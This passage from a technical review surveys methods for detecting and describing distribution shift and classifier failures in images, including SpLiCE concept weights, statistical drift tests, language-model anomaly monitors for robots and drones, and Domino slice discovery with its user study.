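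In one of RadDiff's published examples, the X-rays in group A show a nasogastric tube, which should run through the nose to the stomach, in an airway instead. This is dangerous because food given through the tube would enter the lung. RadDiff wrongly answered that group A had more breathing tubes above the carina, the point where the windpipe divides. Breathing tubes belong there, so the answer described a dangerous error as normal care.

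Shen and colleagues did not test whether RadDiff's descriptions lead to better or worse decisions about a classifier. The closest evidence is about individual diagnoses. *Inequity in imaging*, a statement from a subcommittee of the European Society of Radiology, cites studies in which incorrect AI output led radiologists to wrong decisions on mammograms, lung nodules and chest X-rays. A false description of a whole group could affect more patients, but a hospital has more time to check it.

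Shen and colleagues recommend that experts review RadDiff's output, especially when the stakes are high. A radiologist could check a description by counting how often the finding appears in random X-rays from both groups, without knowing which group each came from. Reading the description is not enough, because "more extensive opacities in both lungs" sounds reasonable for almost any group of sick patients. Even if the count confirms the description, the hospital still has to measure the classifier's errors on its own labelled images, since a true difference between the groups may not affect the classifier.

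## Tracking visual concepts over time

A hospital can compare its X-rays with another hospital's just once, but the company with the traffic camera has to repeat its comparison every week because fog or horse-drawn carts can appear at any time. VisDiff generates new phrases on each run, so its output is hard to compare from week to week. If each image instead gets a weight for every word in a fixed list, an engineer can plot how those weights change over time. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (Bhalla, Oesterling et al., 2024) describes a way to get such weights from CLIP.

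### How SpLiCE turns an embedding into words

SpLiCE approximates an image's embedding with a combination of a few word embeddings. Its components are already words, so unlike LatentDiff's SAE features, they don't need to be named afterwards. The method also needs no training.

Bhalla and colleagues built the vocabulary from the captions in LAION-400M. They took the 10,000 most common words and the 5,000 most common two-word phrases, after removing near-duplicates and phrases that mean little more than their separate words. Many ImageNet classes are animals that need a longer name, such as the red-breasted merganser, and adding the class names to the vocabulary improved accuracy considerably.

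SpLiCE corrects for the modality gap by subtracting the average COCO image embedding from each image embedding and the average vocabulary embedding from each word embedding, then rescaling the results to length 1. Bhalla and colleagues checked whether this removes useful content by decomposing the average image embedding. The decomposition gave words like "flickr", "posed" and "pics", which suit photographs in general.

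With z for the centred image embedding, C for the table of centred word embeddings and w for the weights, SpLiCE solves

$$\min_{w\ge 0}\ \lVert Cw-z\rVert_2^2+2\lambda\lVert w\rVert_1$$

The second term keeps most weights at zero, as in SAE training. Most experiments used a λ of around 0.2 to 0.3, which left 5 to 20 words per image. Weights cannot be negative, since "minus tiger" has no clear meaning. CLIP also represents negation poorly. Before centring, the embeddings of a word and of the same word after "not" had an average cosine similarity of 0.87, which suggests that CLIP may also represent GSCLIP's negated sentences poorly.

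For example, suppose the vocabulary has four words whose embeddings are at right angles to one another. The best weight for a word is then its similarity to the image minus λ, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.25 and invented similarities, a picture of a foggy street gives these weights.

| Word | Similarity | Weight | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| road | 0.60 | 0.35 | 47% |
| car | 0.55 | 0.30 | 40% |
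| fog | 0.35 | 0.10 | 13% |
| night | 0.10 | 0 | 0% |

If the fog lifts and the other similarities stay the same, "car" keeps its weight of 0.30 but its share rises to 46%. So on a plot of shares, a word's share can change simply because another word's weight did.

Real vocabularies also contain overlapping words, such as "fog" and "mist", that may both fit a picture, and a small change in the image can move weight from one to the other. *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) reports that SpLiCE puts most of the weight on its first few concepts. It also reports that deleting one matched concept noticeably lowered the measured similarity between two videos with the same location, subject and objects. Averaging over many images should reduce this problem, and an engineer can also add up the weights of related words.

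The words keep much of what CLIP needs for classification. With 20 to 35 words per image, accuracy was 66% instead of 67% on a set of scenes (SUN397), though it fell from 92% to 83% on a set of everyday objects (VOC 2007). But embeddings rebuilt from the words were often no closer to the originals than embeddings rebuilt from random vectors. Bhalla and colleagues think the missing information is mostly non-semantic, such as lighting and camera orientation. A company that has just replaced its camera would want to know about changes like these. The words do capture some information of this kind, since one decomposition included "macro shot" and another "blackandwhite bw".

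### Cars by year and birds by split

Stanford Cars contains photographs of cars from 1991 to 2012, labelled by make and year. Bhalla and colleagues decomposed the photographs for each year and plotted the share of weight on "convertible" and "yellow" against the true percentages of convertibles and yellow cars. The curves generally rose and fell together, including during a rise in brightly coloured sports cars in the early 2000s. The weights have no meaningful unit, so the curve for "yellow" can show that yellow cars became more common but not what percentage were yellow. The years refer to the cars and not to when the photographs were taken, so this is a fixed collection sorted by year rather than a stream of new photographs.

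Their second study used Waterbirds, a dataset whose training images mostly show landbirds against land backgrounds. The validation and test splits are more balanced. For each class, the researchers measured the distance between the concept weights of each pair of splits.

| Class | Training and validation | Training and test | Validation and test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 0.0182 | 0.0182 | 0.005 |
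| Waterbirds | 0.0229 | 0.0188 | 0.009 |

The validation and test splits are much closer to each other than either is to training, as they should be. One reason is the weight on "bamboo". For landbirds, it was 0.0196 in training and 0.010 in the other two splits. For waterbirds, it was 0.0007 in training and 0.008 in the others. If the distances are Euclidean, "bamboo" alone accounts for over a quarter of the squared distance between the training and validation landbirds.

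This comparison requires knowing each bird's class. If both classes were equally common and an engineer pooled them, the average weight on "bamboo" would be 0.0102 in training and 0.009 in validation, and most of the change would disappear. A company rarely has correct labels for new images. It could group them by the classifier's predictions, but the classifier may misclassify the birds that appear against an unusual background.

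In the car study, Bhalla and colleagues chose the two concepts in advance and checked them against labels. The match is good evidence that the weights can follow a known change, but much weaker evidence that an engineer could find an unknown one among 15,000 curves, many of which will move by chance.

### Following parts of CLIP instead of words

In *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, Bu and Gandelsman (2025) repeated the car study with internal parts of CLIP. They used a version whose image encoder is a ResNet followed by a layer of attention heads, each of which combines information from across the image differently. They split the image embedding into a sum of contributions, one for each pairing of a neuron in the last convolutional layer with an attention head.

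Each contribution lies in the shared image-text space, so it can be compared with words. It also points in nearly the same direction for every image. When Bu and Gandelsman replaced each pair's contributions with a single direction, accuracy on ImageNet stayed at 70.7%. Doing the same for whole neurons lowered it to 66.9%.

To track "yellow", the researchers selected the five pairs whose directions were closest to that word and divided the size of those pairs' contributions by the size of the whole embedding. The resulting scores correlated with the labels at an average of 0.85 for "yellow" and 0.71 for "convertible". Here too, they chose the concepts in advance and checked them against labels.

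For these figures, Bu and Gandelsman used the point-biserial correlation, which relates a yes-or-no label to a score, and averaged it across years. The figures therefore probably show how well the score separates yellow cars from other cars within a year, not how closely the curve follows the trend. The paper, however, presents them as correlations between proportions.

One pass through CLIP produces tens of thousands of these contributions, so the method suits large collections. It is weak at naming a change that nobody expected, because many pairs respond to several unrelated things, and one pair that responds strongly to pictures of people had "cnn" as its best-matching word.

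Both methods describe how CLIP represents the images, which may differ from how the monitored model represents them. In *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023) trained a single linear layer to translate another vision model's features into CLIP's space, where they can be compared with text. They compared ImageNet with ObjectNet, whose photographs come from people's homes, and found a large change in similarity to "indoors". With such a layer, the company could track "fog" as its own traffic classifier represents it.

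### Testing whether anything has changed

Statistical shift detection asks only whether two sets of images come from the same distribution. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared many such tests. The best overall used the monitored classifier itself. It runs the classifier on both sets and compares the softmax outputs for each class with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

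$$Z=\sup_v\lvert F_{\text{ref}}(v)-F_{\text{new}}(v)\rvert$$

Suppose 70% of the old images and 85% of the new ones have an output for "car" below 0.9. The gap at that value is 0.15, and Z is the largest gap at any value. Since there is one test per class, Rabanser and colleagues apply the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With ten classes and a level of 0.05, at least one p-value has to be below 0.005 to detect a shift.

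They simulated shifts such as noise, rotation and missing classes on two sets of small images. The table shows how often this test detected these shifts.

| New images | 10% of images affected | 50% affected | All affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25% | 53% | 64% |
| 1,000 | 54% | 72% | 84% |
| 10,000 | 66% | 85% | 86% |

The output is a p-value, which doesn't show what changed. For example, the researchers' tests found a difference between the original training and test images of MNIST, the handwritten digits. To identify it, they used a second classifier to pick out the most distinctive images, as LatentDiff does. Many were sixes, and the training sixes leaned slightly further to the right than the test sixes. SpLiCE would probably not have found this difference, because it is in the angle of a stroke, which has no common name. The difference did not make the digit classifier less accurate.

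### A monitoring procedure

Statistical tests and concept weights can be combined as follows.

1. **Reference window.** Choose images on which the classifier's accuracy is known. They should cover the normal range of hours, weekdays and weather.
2. **Current window.** Collect recent images over a comparable range of hours and days.
3. **Test.** Compare the classifier's outputs in the two windows, and continue only if the difference is significant.
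4. **Description.** Compute the average concept weights in both windows. List the words that changed most, with p-values corrected for the number of words, and show images in which those words have high weights.
5. **Human check.** Check the words with a blind count on random images, as a radiologist could for RadDiff, and measure the classifier's errors on some labelled new images.

Because the test comes first, chance movements in thousands of words cannot raise an alarm by themselves, but a change the test misses is never described. If the company already worries about fog, it should track that word separately.

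The window must contain enough images to detect the change. Suppose a word applies to 10% of the reference images, and the reference set is so large that this share is practically certain. The table gives the approximate number of independent new images needed for an 80% chance of detecting an increase, with a Bonferroni correction at an overall significance level of 0.05.

| Words tested | Required p-value | Increase to 20% | Increase to 12% |
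|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 85 | 1,900 |
| 20 | 0.0025 | 155 | 3,500 |
| 15,000 | 0.0000033 | 300 | 7,000 |

Testing the whole vocabulary of 15,000 words instead of 20 words only doubles the number of images needed. The size of the change affects that number far more. If the camera supplies 200 usable images a day, finding the small increase among all the words takes 35 days.

Consecutive frames of the same parked car are not independent, so a camera that records thousands of frames a day may supply far fewer usable ones. Rabanser and colleagues leave such correlated streams as an open problem. A window shorter than a day can also cause nightfall to be flagged as a shift, but a long window reacts slowly. Three days after a sudden change, only 10% of the images in a 30-day window date from after it, and the simulations above show how hard that is to detect.

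### False alarms and delay

Repeating the test also makes a false alarm more likely. If nothing changes and the company runs an independent test at the 0.05 level every day, it has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) instead simulates a stream without any change and sets the threshold so that the chance of a false alarm over the whole run is 5%.

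The car and bird studies raise no alarms, so they cannot show how often SpLiCE or the neuron-head method would give a false alarm, how long either would take to detect a change, or how many changes it would miss. The available figures for these measures come from monitors that output numbers rather than words.

Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on a table of census data. One common detector, the Population Stability Index, gave a false alarm on all 30 days with 50 records a day, on about 12 days with 150, and on fewer than two with 200. A detector called MMD gave almost no false alarms but missed nearly every real change. The KS test did best, averaging fewer than one false alarm a month and detecting changes on up to 90% of the days that had them. Singh writes that the Bonferroni correction greatly reduced false alarms, but the published counts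 are identical with and without it. The data had 14 columns, and 14 independent uncorrected tests would give a false alarm on about half of all days, so the "uncorrected" runs probably included a correction.

Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, tested windows of 16, 32 and 64 aerial photographs. Larger windows generally detected more shifts, though one test did well even with 16. They measured computing time but not the time needed to fill a window. At one photograph a minute, filling a window of 64 would take over an hour. Detectors that judge each photograph separately avoid this wait, which matters for a robot that has to react to a single observation. However, their AUROC was only 0.71 to 0.77 in the main comparison.

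*Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI* (Merkow, Dorfner and colleagues, 2024) reports the most realistic test, which used 90,581 chest X-ray studies taken at Massachusetts General Hospital between July 2019 and June 2021. The researchers replayed the studies in order through MMC+, a monitor that combines changes in the images, their metadata and a classifier's outputs into one score. MMC+ used a 30-day window that moved forward one day at a time. The researchers took 10 March 2020, when Massachusetts declared a COVID-19 emergency, as the start of the shift.

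MMC+ gave no false alarms in the 234 windows before that date and missed 27 of the 479 windows after it. The misses appear to be the first 27 windows, which would mean the alarm came about four weeks late. Merkow and colleagues attribute this delay to the long window, which at first still contained many older X-rays. The lack of false alarms is limited evidence of reliability, because neighbouring windows share 29 of their 30 days and the 234 windows therefore amount to only about eight separate months. Most of those months also supplied the data for training the classifier or setting the baseline.

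An alarm from MMC+ did not always mean worse performance. While the score was high, the classifier became much less accurate at detecting enlarged hearts, but it sometimes improved at detecting collapsed lung tissue. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) therefore tests for an excessive loss of performance rather than for any change in the data. This kind of alarm should not go off for harmless differences such as the leaning sixes, but an engineer would still need a description to learn what had changed.

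## Turning a description into a robot's response

A robot may have only seconds to react to a single unexpected image, whereas a monitor that compares weeks of images can wait until it has collected them. A description helps the robot only if it leads to a suitable action within those seconds.

In *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models*, Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues (2023) studied what they call semantic anomalies, misleading combinations of familiar things. In their main example, a Tesla encountered a truck carrying traffic lights that were switched off, and the car's display showed a stream of traffic lights going past. The car correctly identified the objects as traffic lights but mistook the cargo for road signals. Trucks and traffic lights are both common in driving data, so a detector that checks each object separately would find nothing unusual.

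### Asking a language model what could go wrong

Elhafsi and colleagues' monitor for a self-driving car works as follows.

1. Twice a second, an object detector called OWL-ViT searches the camera image for phrases that combine an object with its surroundings, such as "near the road".
2. The monitor puts the phrases it finds into a prompt for a language model.
3. For each object, the language model answers whether it is common, whether it could influence the car, whether the car can drive safely near it, and whether it could cause an unsafe manoeuvre.
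4. The language model then classifies the whole scene as normal or anomalous.

The prompt includes a worked example in which a pedestrian carries a bright green balloon that the car might mistake for a green light.

The researchers tested the monitor in the CARLA driving simulator, where the anomalies made the car stop in unsafe places such as the middle of a junction. They then repeated the test with correct scene descriptions instead of OWL-ViT's.

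| | OWL-ViT's descriptions | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Detected: stop sign on a billboard | 94% | 100% |
| Detected: traffic lights on a truck | 84% | 100% |
| Detected: strange object, such as an elephant | 100% | 100% |
| False alarms: drives with ordinary stop signs | 9% | 3% |
| False alarms: drives with ordinary traffic lights | 46% | 15% |
| False alarms: all normal observations | 22% | 8% |

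Most of the errors came from turning the image into text. In one case, OWL-ViT described a real stop sign as an image of a stop sign on a billboard. Omissions are just as harmful. If the detector reports "a traffic light" and leaves out the truck, the language model receives a description of an ordinary street and cannot recover the missing fact.

The detection rates are also less impressive than they look. An anomaly counted as detected if the monitor raised an alarm at any point while the anomaly was in view, whereas false alarms were counted for each observation. In the drives with anomalies, the false-alarm rate was 12%. A monitor that raised alarms at random at that rate would catch 72% of anomalies that stayed in view for five seconds, or ten observations. Still, two conventional detectors scored by the same rule did much worse. One, based on the object detector's uncertainty, caught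 30% of the anomalies. The other, based on how far the image features lay from those of normal drives, caught 48%.

On a separate task, finding the object detector's own mistakes, the language model caught only 9%, while the uncertainty-based detector caught 80% at a similar false-alarm rate. The language model receives only the text description, which can seem normal even when it is wrong.

### When a sensible warning does not predict failure

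The second experiment used a simulated robot arm that had to put coloured blocks into bowls. Elhafsi and colleagues added either a neutral object or one that resembled a block or bowl, such as a spatula with a square purple head. Given correct descriptions of the objects, the language model flagged 86% of the lookalikes and 16% of the neutral objects. An autoencoder, which flags images that it reconstructs badly, flagged 51% of the lookalikes and 24% of the neutral objects.

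These judgments agreed well with human ones, but they did not predict which attempts would fail. With a lookalike on the table, the language model raised an alarm in 83% of the failed attempts and 90% of the successful ones. The arm also failed about 30% of the time with no added object, often by reaching for empty parts of the table. So a warning like "The spatula resembles a purple block" can be true and reasonable without explaining a particular failure.

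### A fast check and a slow decision

Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024) added a way for the robot to respond in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*. Their system, AESOP, calls the slow language model only after a fast check finds something unusual.

1. Before deployment, engineers collect observations from normal operation, turn them into text with an object detector, and store the text embeddings.
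2. During operation, AESOP embeds each new description and compares it with the stored ones.
3. If the new description is too different from all of them, AESOP sends it to a language model, which decides whether the anomaly matters.
4. The language model either lets the robot continue or picks one of several fallbacks, such as landing in a field.
5. While the robot waits for the answer, its planner keeps those fallbacks within reach.

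With e<sub>t</sub> for the new embedding and e<sub>i</sub> for a stored one, the simplest anomaly score is

$$s(e_t)=-\max_i \frac{e_i\cdot e_t}{\lVert e_i\rVert\,\lVert e_t\rVert}$$

so a higher score means that even the most similar stored observation is quite different. The main experiments used the five most similar observations and set the threshold so that about 95% of normal observations pass.

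The delay parameter K is the largest number of time steps that the language model may need to answer. At each step, the planner computes one path towards the robot's goal and one towards each fallback. With u<sup>(i)</sup> for the control commands on the path to fallback i, it requires

$$u^{(i)}_{t+k}=u^{(j)}_{t+k}\quad\text{for } k=0,\dots,K$$

for every pair of fallbacks i and j. Because the paths are identical until the answer is due, the robot can follow them without yet knowing which fallback it will need. In practice, it usually slows down.

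Suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s². Its fallback is to stop in a lay-by that ends 40 metres ahead. The planner works in steps of 0.1 seconds and allows the language model two seconds, so K is 20. The table shows how far the car travels. All figures are invented.

| While waiting | When the answer arrives | After stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Keep to 15 m/s, answer after 2 s | 30 m | 52.5 m |
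| Brake to 10 m/s, answer after 2 s | 22.5 m | 32.5 m |
| Brake to 10 m/s, answer after 4 s | 42.5 m | 52.5 m |

At full speed, the car overshoots the lay-by even if the language model answers correctly. If the car slows down at once, it can still stop in time, or speed up again if the anomaly is harmless. In the last row, K is too small, so the car passes the lay-by before the answer arrives.

### How well AESOP works

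In 500 simulated drone flights, AESOP reached the language model's chosen landing area every time. A planner that kept fallback paths available but ignored the delay succeeded in 23% of flights, and one that started planning a fallback only after the answer arrived succeeded in 15%. This is a clean test of the delay constraint, but a flight counted as a success if the drone reached the chosen area, even if that area was the wrong choice. The simulation also assumed that every answer arrived within 1.5 seconds, and Sinha and colleagues had already proved roughly the 100% result under that assumption.

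On a small computer suitable for a drone, detecting the objects and embedding the description took about 0.05 seconds in total. GPT-3.5, queried over the internet and asked to reason step by step, took 3.1 seconds on average, and GPT-4 took 18.9. In a text-only test of whether an anomaly called for a fallback, GPT-4 was right in 90% of cases and GPT-3.5 in 77%. A drone flying at 2.5 m/s, about the average speed in one simulated flight, would travel 47 metres while waiting for GPT-4. Both models are now old, but the trade-off between speed and accuracy remains.

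Sinha and colleagues also flew a real drone, using GPT-3.5 as the language model. The drone diverted to a second landing box when another drone occupied the first, and went to a holding zone when both were occupied. An unfamiliar keyboard on the ground triggered the fast check, but the language model correctly let the landing continue. This second stage is useful because a robot that aborted its task for every new object would accomplish little. The flights demonstrate that the parts work together, but they don't provide a success rate.

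### Preparing the answer in advance

Some of the slow reasoning can happen before anything goes wrong. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) describes FORTRESS, in which a VLM regularly receives the robot's camera image and marks places that match a fallback description, such as "empty, horizontal building roofs". Another model lists general dangers, such as "near human" or "high temperature". When a separate monitor raises an alarm, FORTRESS embeds descriptions of the objects near each possible path and avoids places where these embeddings are unusually close to that of a listed danger.

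On the drone's computer, marking the landing places took 5.8 seconds and listing the dangers took between 3.7 and 15.7 seconds, depending on the model. After an alarm, checking for danger took 0.011 seconds and planning a path took 1.3 seconds. The drone still needs over a second to respond, but it no longer has to wait for a large model.

In CARLA, FORTRESS found safe landing plans more than 90% of the time. Ganai and colleagues compared it with a planner based on AESOP that used the same VLM to find landing places. That planner avoided collisions but sometimes chose roofs with people or a fire engine nearby. Another planner kept four metres away from every detected object, whether dangerous or not, and often found no path. Ganai and colleagues also flew a real drone that found safe roofs in a model city, although motion-capture sensors supplied its position.

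Preparation can fail because a landing place may become unsafe after the VLM has marked it, or because a danger may match nothing on the list. FORTRESS deals with the first problem by rechecking the surroundings and replanning, but this works only if the object detector registers the change.

### Letting a VLM choose from the image

*Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) presents Semantic Lookout, a system for small autonomous vessels, designed for the time between an alarm and a human operator taking control. It gives the VLM the camera image itself, with up to 15 numbered paths drawn over open water. The VLM writes what it sees, what this implies and what the vessel should do, then picks a path or tells the vessel to hold its position. The vessel also holds its position if the reply is unusable. The operator can take over at any time.

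The researchers tested 21 combinations of models and settings on 40 harbour scenes, ten each with a diver's flag, a person in the water, a fire or a warning sign. An image generator had added the fires and the signs. At least 11 people judged which paths were acceptable and which was best. The best-performing VLM was GPT-5 at low reasoning effort. The table shows how often the majority vote over three of its answers agreed with the people's judgements.

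| Method | Acceptable choice | Best choice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, low effort | 27 of 40 | 19 of 40 |
| Always hold position | 18 of 40 | 15 of 40 |
| Always steer furthest to starboard | 20 of 40 | 5 of 40 |

Christensen and colleagues conclude that the VLM outperforms rules that ignore what the scene means. It probably does, but the evidence is limited. It beat the starboard rule by seven scenes, and they selected this model because it did best on the same 40 scenes. Each call took about 16 seconds.

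In simulations of moving away from the fires, the VLM's choices left the vessel an average of 3.5 metres further from the fire after a minute. The change ranged from 0.9 metres closer to 19.5 metres further away, so a few scenes account for much of the average. After ten seconds, the vessel was on average 0.3 metres closer than at the start.

The system also ran five times on a real vessel, with a diver's flag as the hazard. It worked from alarm to human takeover, but someone raised the alarm by hand and the VLM took about 30 seconds, which is too slow for many emergencies. Human takeover could also take more than 20 seconds, according to a study of inland vessels cited by Christensen and colleagues.

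VLMs can also correct a robot arm during a task. The VLM in *FailSafe* (2025) takes over every ten steps to check for a failure and, if it finds one, outputs movements the arm can execute directly. This raised the success rates of two strong control models by 8.0% and 4.0%. *Guardian* (2025) writes out its reasoning and then judges whether a plan or a completed step is correct, but it does not output corrective movements.

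### What the words contribute

Text can make an anomaly score less sensitive to irrelevant details, although the score does not need human-readable words. Sinha and colleagues tested this in CARLA by comparing text embeddings of detected objects with CLIP embeddings of the whole image. CLIP caught 86% of the anomalies with 5% false alarms when its stored images came from the same routes. When the stored images came only from other routes, false alarms rose to 57% because CLIP treated unfamiliar scenery as an anomaly. The best text model caught 95% with 5% false alarms, although it was given correct object lists. The text contains only what the detector reports, so it leaves out the scenery but can also leave out the truck.

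The wording of the dangers also affects accuracy. Ganai and colleagues replaced their list of about ten dangers with the single word "safe" and measured how close each description was to it. On data from a four-legged robot in a room under construction, the best balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on safe and unsafe descriptions, fell from 0.90 to 0.63. With specific dangers, the system could distinguish a ladder from a person standing on one. But the 0.90 depended on the embedding model, and two others reached only 0.73 and 0.66 with the same list. Asking a reasoning model directly gave up to 0.87 but took about three seconds.

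Written reasoning can also improve the choice of action. In Sinha and colleagues' test of whether an anomaly required a fallback, GPT-4 was right 79% of the time when it answered immediately and 90% when it first assessed each object in writing. On a simpler set of warehouse scenes, it made no errors either way. So the benefit depends on how hard the decision is, and the robot has to wait longer for an answer.

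Greer and colleagues found that giving a driving planner image-text embeddings of whole scenes did not make its predicted paths more accurate. Short instructions written by people, in the style of a passenger's requests, did reduce rare but severe planning failures. This suggests that suitable instructions can help a planner, but it does not show that a VLM can write them.

The evidence is weakest for descriptions as an aid to human operators. Christensen and colleagues interviewed operators after the five runs on the water. The operators preferred short phrases to dense text and wanted the hazard marked in the camera view, with its distance and direction. All five runs included the VLM's text, so they cannot show whether it helped anyone take over more quickly or safely.

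A fluent description could mislead an operator. In the offline tests, some of the VLMs' worst descriptions missed the hazard but still gave sensible-sounding advice such as "slow down" or "keep clear". Diver's flags were the most common problem, and 64% of the descriptions of those scenes scored in the lowest quarter overall. An operator who read only "keep clear" might steer well away from the buoy without knowing that people could be underwater.

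## Describing where a classifier fails, and testing whether the description is right

An engineer can look for a classifier's weak spots before installing it in a robot or a car. If the test images have correct labels, the engineer knows which ones the classifier gets wrong and only has to find out what those images have in common. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) automates this by looking for slices, or groups of images, in which errors are concentrated and giving each slice a short description.

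### How Domino finds and names a slice

1. Embed every labelled image with CLIP, or with a medical equivalent for X-rays.
2. Sort the images into 25 groups, so that the images in a group look similar and mostly share the same true label and the same prediction.
3. Keep the groups in which the labels and the predictions differ most.
4. Average the embeddings in each group, and subtract the average embedding of the group's most common class.
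5. From a prepared list of phrases, return the one whose text embedding has the largest dot product with the result.

Step 2 uses a mixture model, which treats each group as a cloud of points in the embedding space with its own typical labels and predictions. With z<sub>i</sub> for the embedding of image i, y<sub>i</sub> for its true label, ŷ<sub>i</sub> for the prediction and S<sub>j</sub> for group j, Domino looks for the groups that maximise

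$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sum_{j=1}^{25}P(S_j)\,P(z_i\mid S_j)\,P(y_i\mid S_j)^{\gamma}\,P(\hat y_i\mid S_j)^{\gamma}$$

P(S<sub>j</sub>) is the share of images in the group. The other factors measure how well the image's embedding, label and prediction fit the group. The exponent γ controls how much weight the label and prediction get relative to the image's appearance, and Eyuboglu and colleagues set it to 10.

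Suppose nearly all the images in a group show foxes, and the classifier calls 80% of the group "dog" and 20% "fox". If two fox pictures have identical embeddings but the classifier calls one "dog" and the other "fox", the misclassified picture fits this group four times as well with γ at 1, and 4<sup>10</sup> (about a million) times as well with γ at 10. Domino therefore tends to group the failures together and put the correctly classified foxes in another group, even if they look the same.

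If the failures are mostly foxes in snow, subtracting the average fox embedding in step 4 should leave something close to "snow". Subtracting embeddings worked badly for Dunlap and colleagues when a decoder wrote a sentence from the result, but Domino only chooses from existing phrases. For ImageNet, each phrase was "a photo of" followed by one of the 10,000 most common words in Wikipedia, so Domino could return "snow" but not "a fox far from the camera".

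### Results on planted slices

To test Domino, Eyuboglu and colleagues created 1,235 settings in which a classifier did badly on a slice they already knew. Of these, 984 used natural images, 221 used chest X-rays and 30 used recordings of brain activity. They planted slices of three types:

- A rare slice is a subclass that makes up only 1% to 10% of its class in the training data.
- A correlation slice contains the exceptions to a pattern in the data, such as collapsed lungs without the usual chest drain.
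- A noisy label slice is a subclass in which up to 30% of the labels are wrong.

Domino found the planted slice in 36% of the settings, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. Its true success rate may be somewhat higher, because a trained classifier can have weaknesses that nobody planted, and finding one of those did not count as a success.

Grouping the images by true label and prediction, without the mixture model, worked better on correlation slices in natural images. Correlation slices make up more than half of the natural-image settings, so an engineer should try this simpler method first.

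Eyuboglu and colleagues scored the descriptions separately, and only on natural images. They counted a description as correct if it contained the slice's name or a WordNet synonym, so they did not need a language model as judge.

| Type of slice | Correct name ranked first | Correct name in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Rare | 34.7% | 57.4% |
| Correlation | 41.0% | 55.4% |
| Noisy label | 39.0% | 48.7% |

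Picking the right word out of thousands this often is a good result, but the first description was still wrong, or at least did not match the name, in about three cases out of five. These tests also make the cause of the errors unusually easy to find, because the researchers created each weakness themselves and the name of the slice is also the reason for the failures. When errors arise naturally, a description can be true but miss the reason, as "fog" did for the traffic classifier that mostly failed at night.

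### True of the slice, but not the cause

Suppose an engineer tests an animal classifier on 1,000 photographs and finds that many of the errors are on photographs taken in snow. Suppose also that the photographers could not get close to the animals in snow, so most of the animals in those photographs are far away.

| Photographs | Number | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow, distant animal | 160 | 80 | 50% |
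| Snow, close animal | 40 | 2 | 5% |
| No snow, distant animal | 80 | 40 | 50% |
| No snow, close animal | 720 | 36 | 5% |

The classifier is wrong on 41% of the pictures with snow and 9.5% of those without, so "snow" accurately describes where it fails. But among animals at the same distance, snow makes no difference to the error rate, so the company would probably gain little by collecting more pictures of close animals in snow.

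The engineer can see this only if someone has recorded the distance, and Domino works without such records. One test is to find more photographs of close animals in snow and distant animals on grass, since these combinations are rare in the original set. Another is to crop the pictures of distant animals so the animals appear larger. If the errors disappear while the snow is still visible, the animals' small size in the pictures probably caused them.

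### Do people draw the right conclusions?

*Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested whether slices help people form correct hypotheses about a model's errors. The 15 participants were computer science students with some machine learning experience. The model had to detect objects in COCO photographs, and the study covered airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli.

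Each participant reviewed 12 slices without knowing which method had produced them. Some came from Domino, some from PlaneSpot, a similar method, and some were random collections of errors. For each slice, participants looked at 20 images with the errors marked, wrote a description of a group of images on which the model did badly, and selected the images that matched it. Three people described each of the 60 slices, giving 180 hypotheses. Because participants wrote the hypotheses themselves, the study tests Domino's slices but not its automatic descriptions.

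Johnson and colleagues then tested the hypotheses on more images. They used CLIP to search for pictures that fitted a description, checked them by hand and kept up to 40. A hypothesis counted as correct if the model's accuracy on these pictures was at least 20 percentage points lower than on a sample of the whole class. They found enough pictures to test 136 of the 180 hypotheses.

| Source of the slice | Correct hypotheses | Matching images, out of 20 |
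|---|---|---|
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |

Domino's advantage over random errors is statistically significant, but PlaneSpot's is not. The check may have favoured Domino slightly, because Domino groups images by their CLIP embeddings and the researchers also used CLIP to find the test images.

The last column matters because earlier studies often judged a slice by its coherence, meaning how well a single description fits its images. Domino's and PlaneSpot's slices were equally coherent, yet people's hypotheses were correct much more often with Domino's. Across individual hypotheses for the two methods, the correlation between the number of matching images and correctness was only 0.06. Even when at least 15 of the 20 images matched, only 60% of the hypotheses were correct, about the same as the average for both methods.

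Johnson and colleagues suggest that the tools pick an unrepresentative sample of each group. For example, if a model misses 10% of 500 pictures of broccoli on pizza, there are 50 failures, more than enough to fill a display of 20. Someone who looks at that display will reasonably conclude that the model fails on these pictures, although it gets 90% of them right. With γ at 10, Domino tends to collect failures, which could easily produce such a sample.

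People also disagreed about what they saw. All three participants gave the same hypothesis for only 25% of the Domino and PlaneSpot slices, and each gave a different one for 30%. An engineer working alone may therefore settle on one plausible explanation without noticing the others.

The study does not test causes. In the snow example, "the model fails in snow" would count as correct whether or not snow causes the errors, because accuracy is 59% on pictures with snow and 84.2% overall. With Domino, 73% of hypotheses correctly predicted where the model does badly, but the share that also identified why may be much lower.

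### Newer tools

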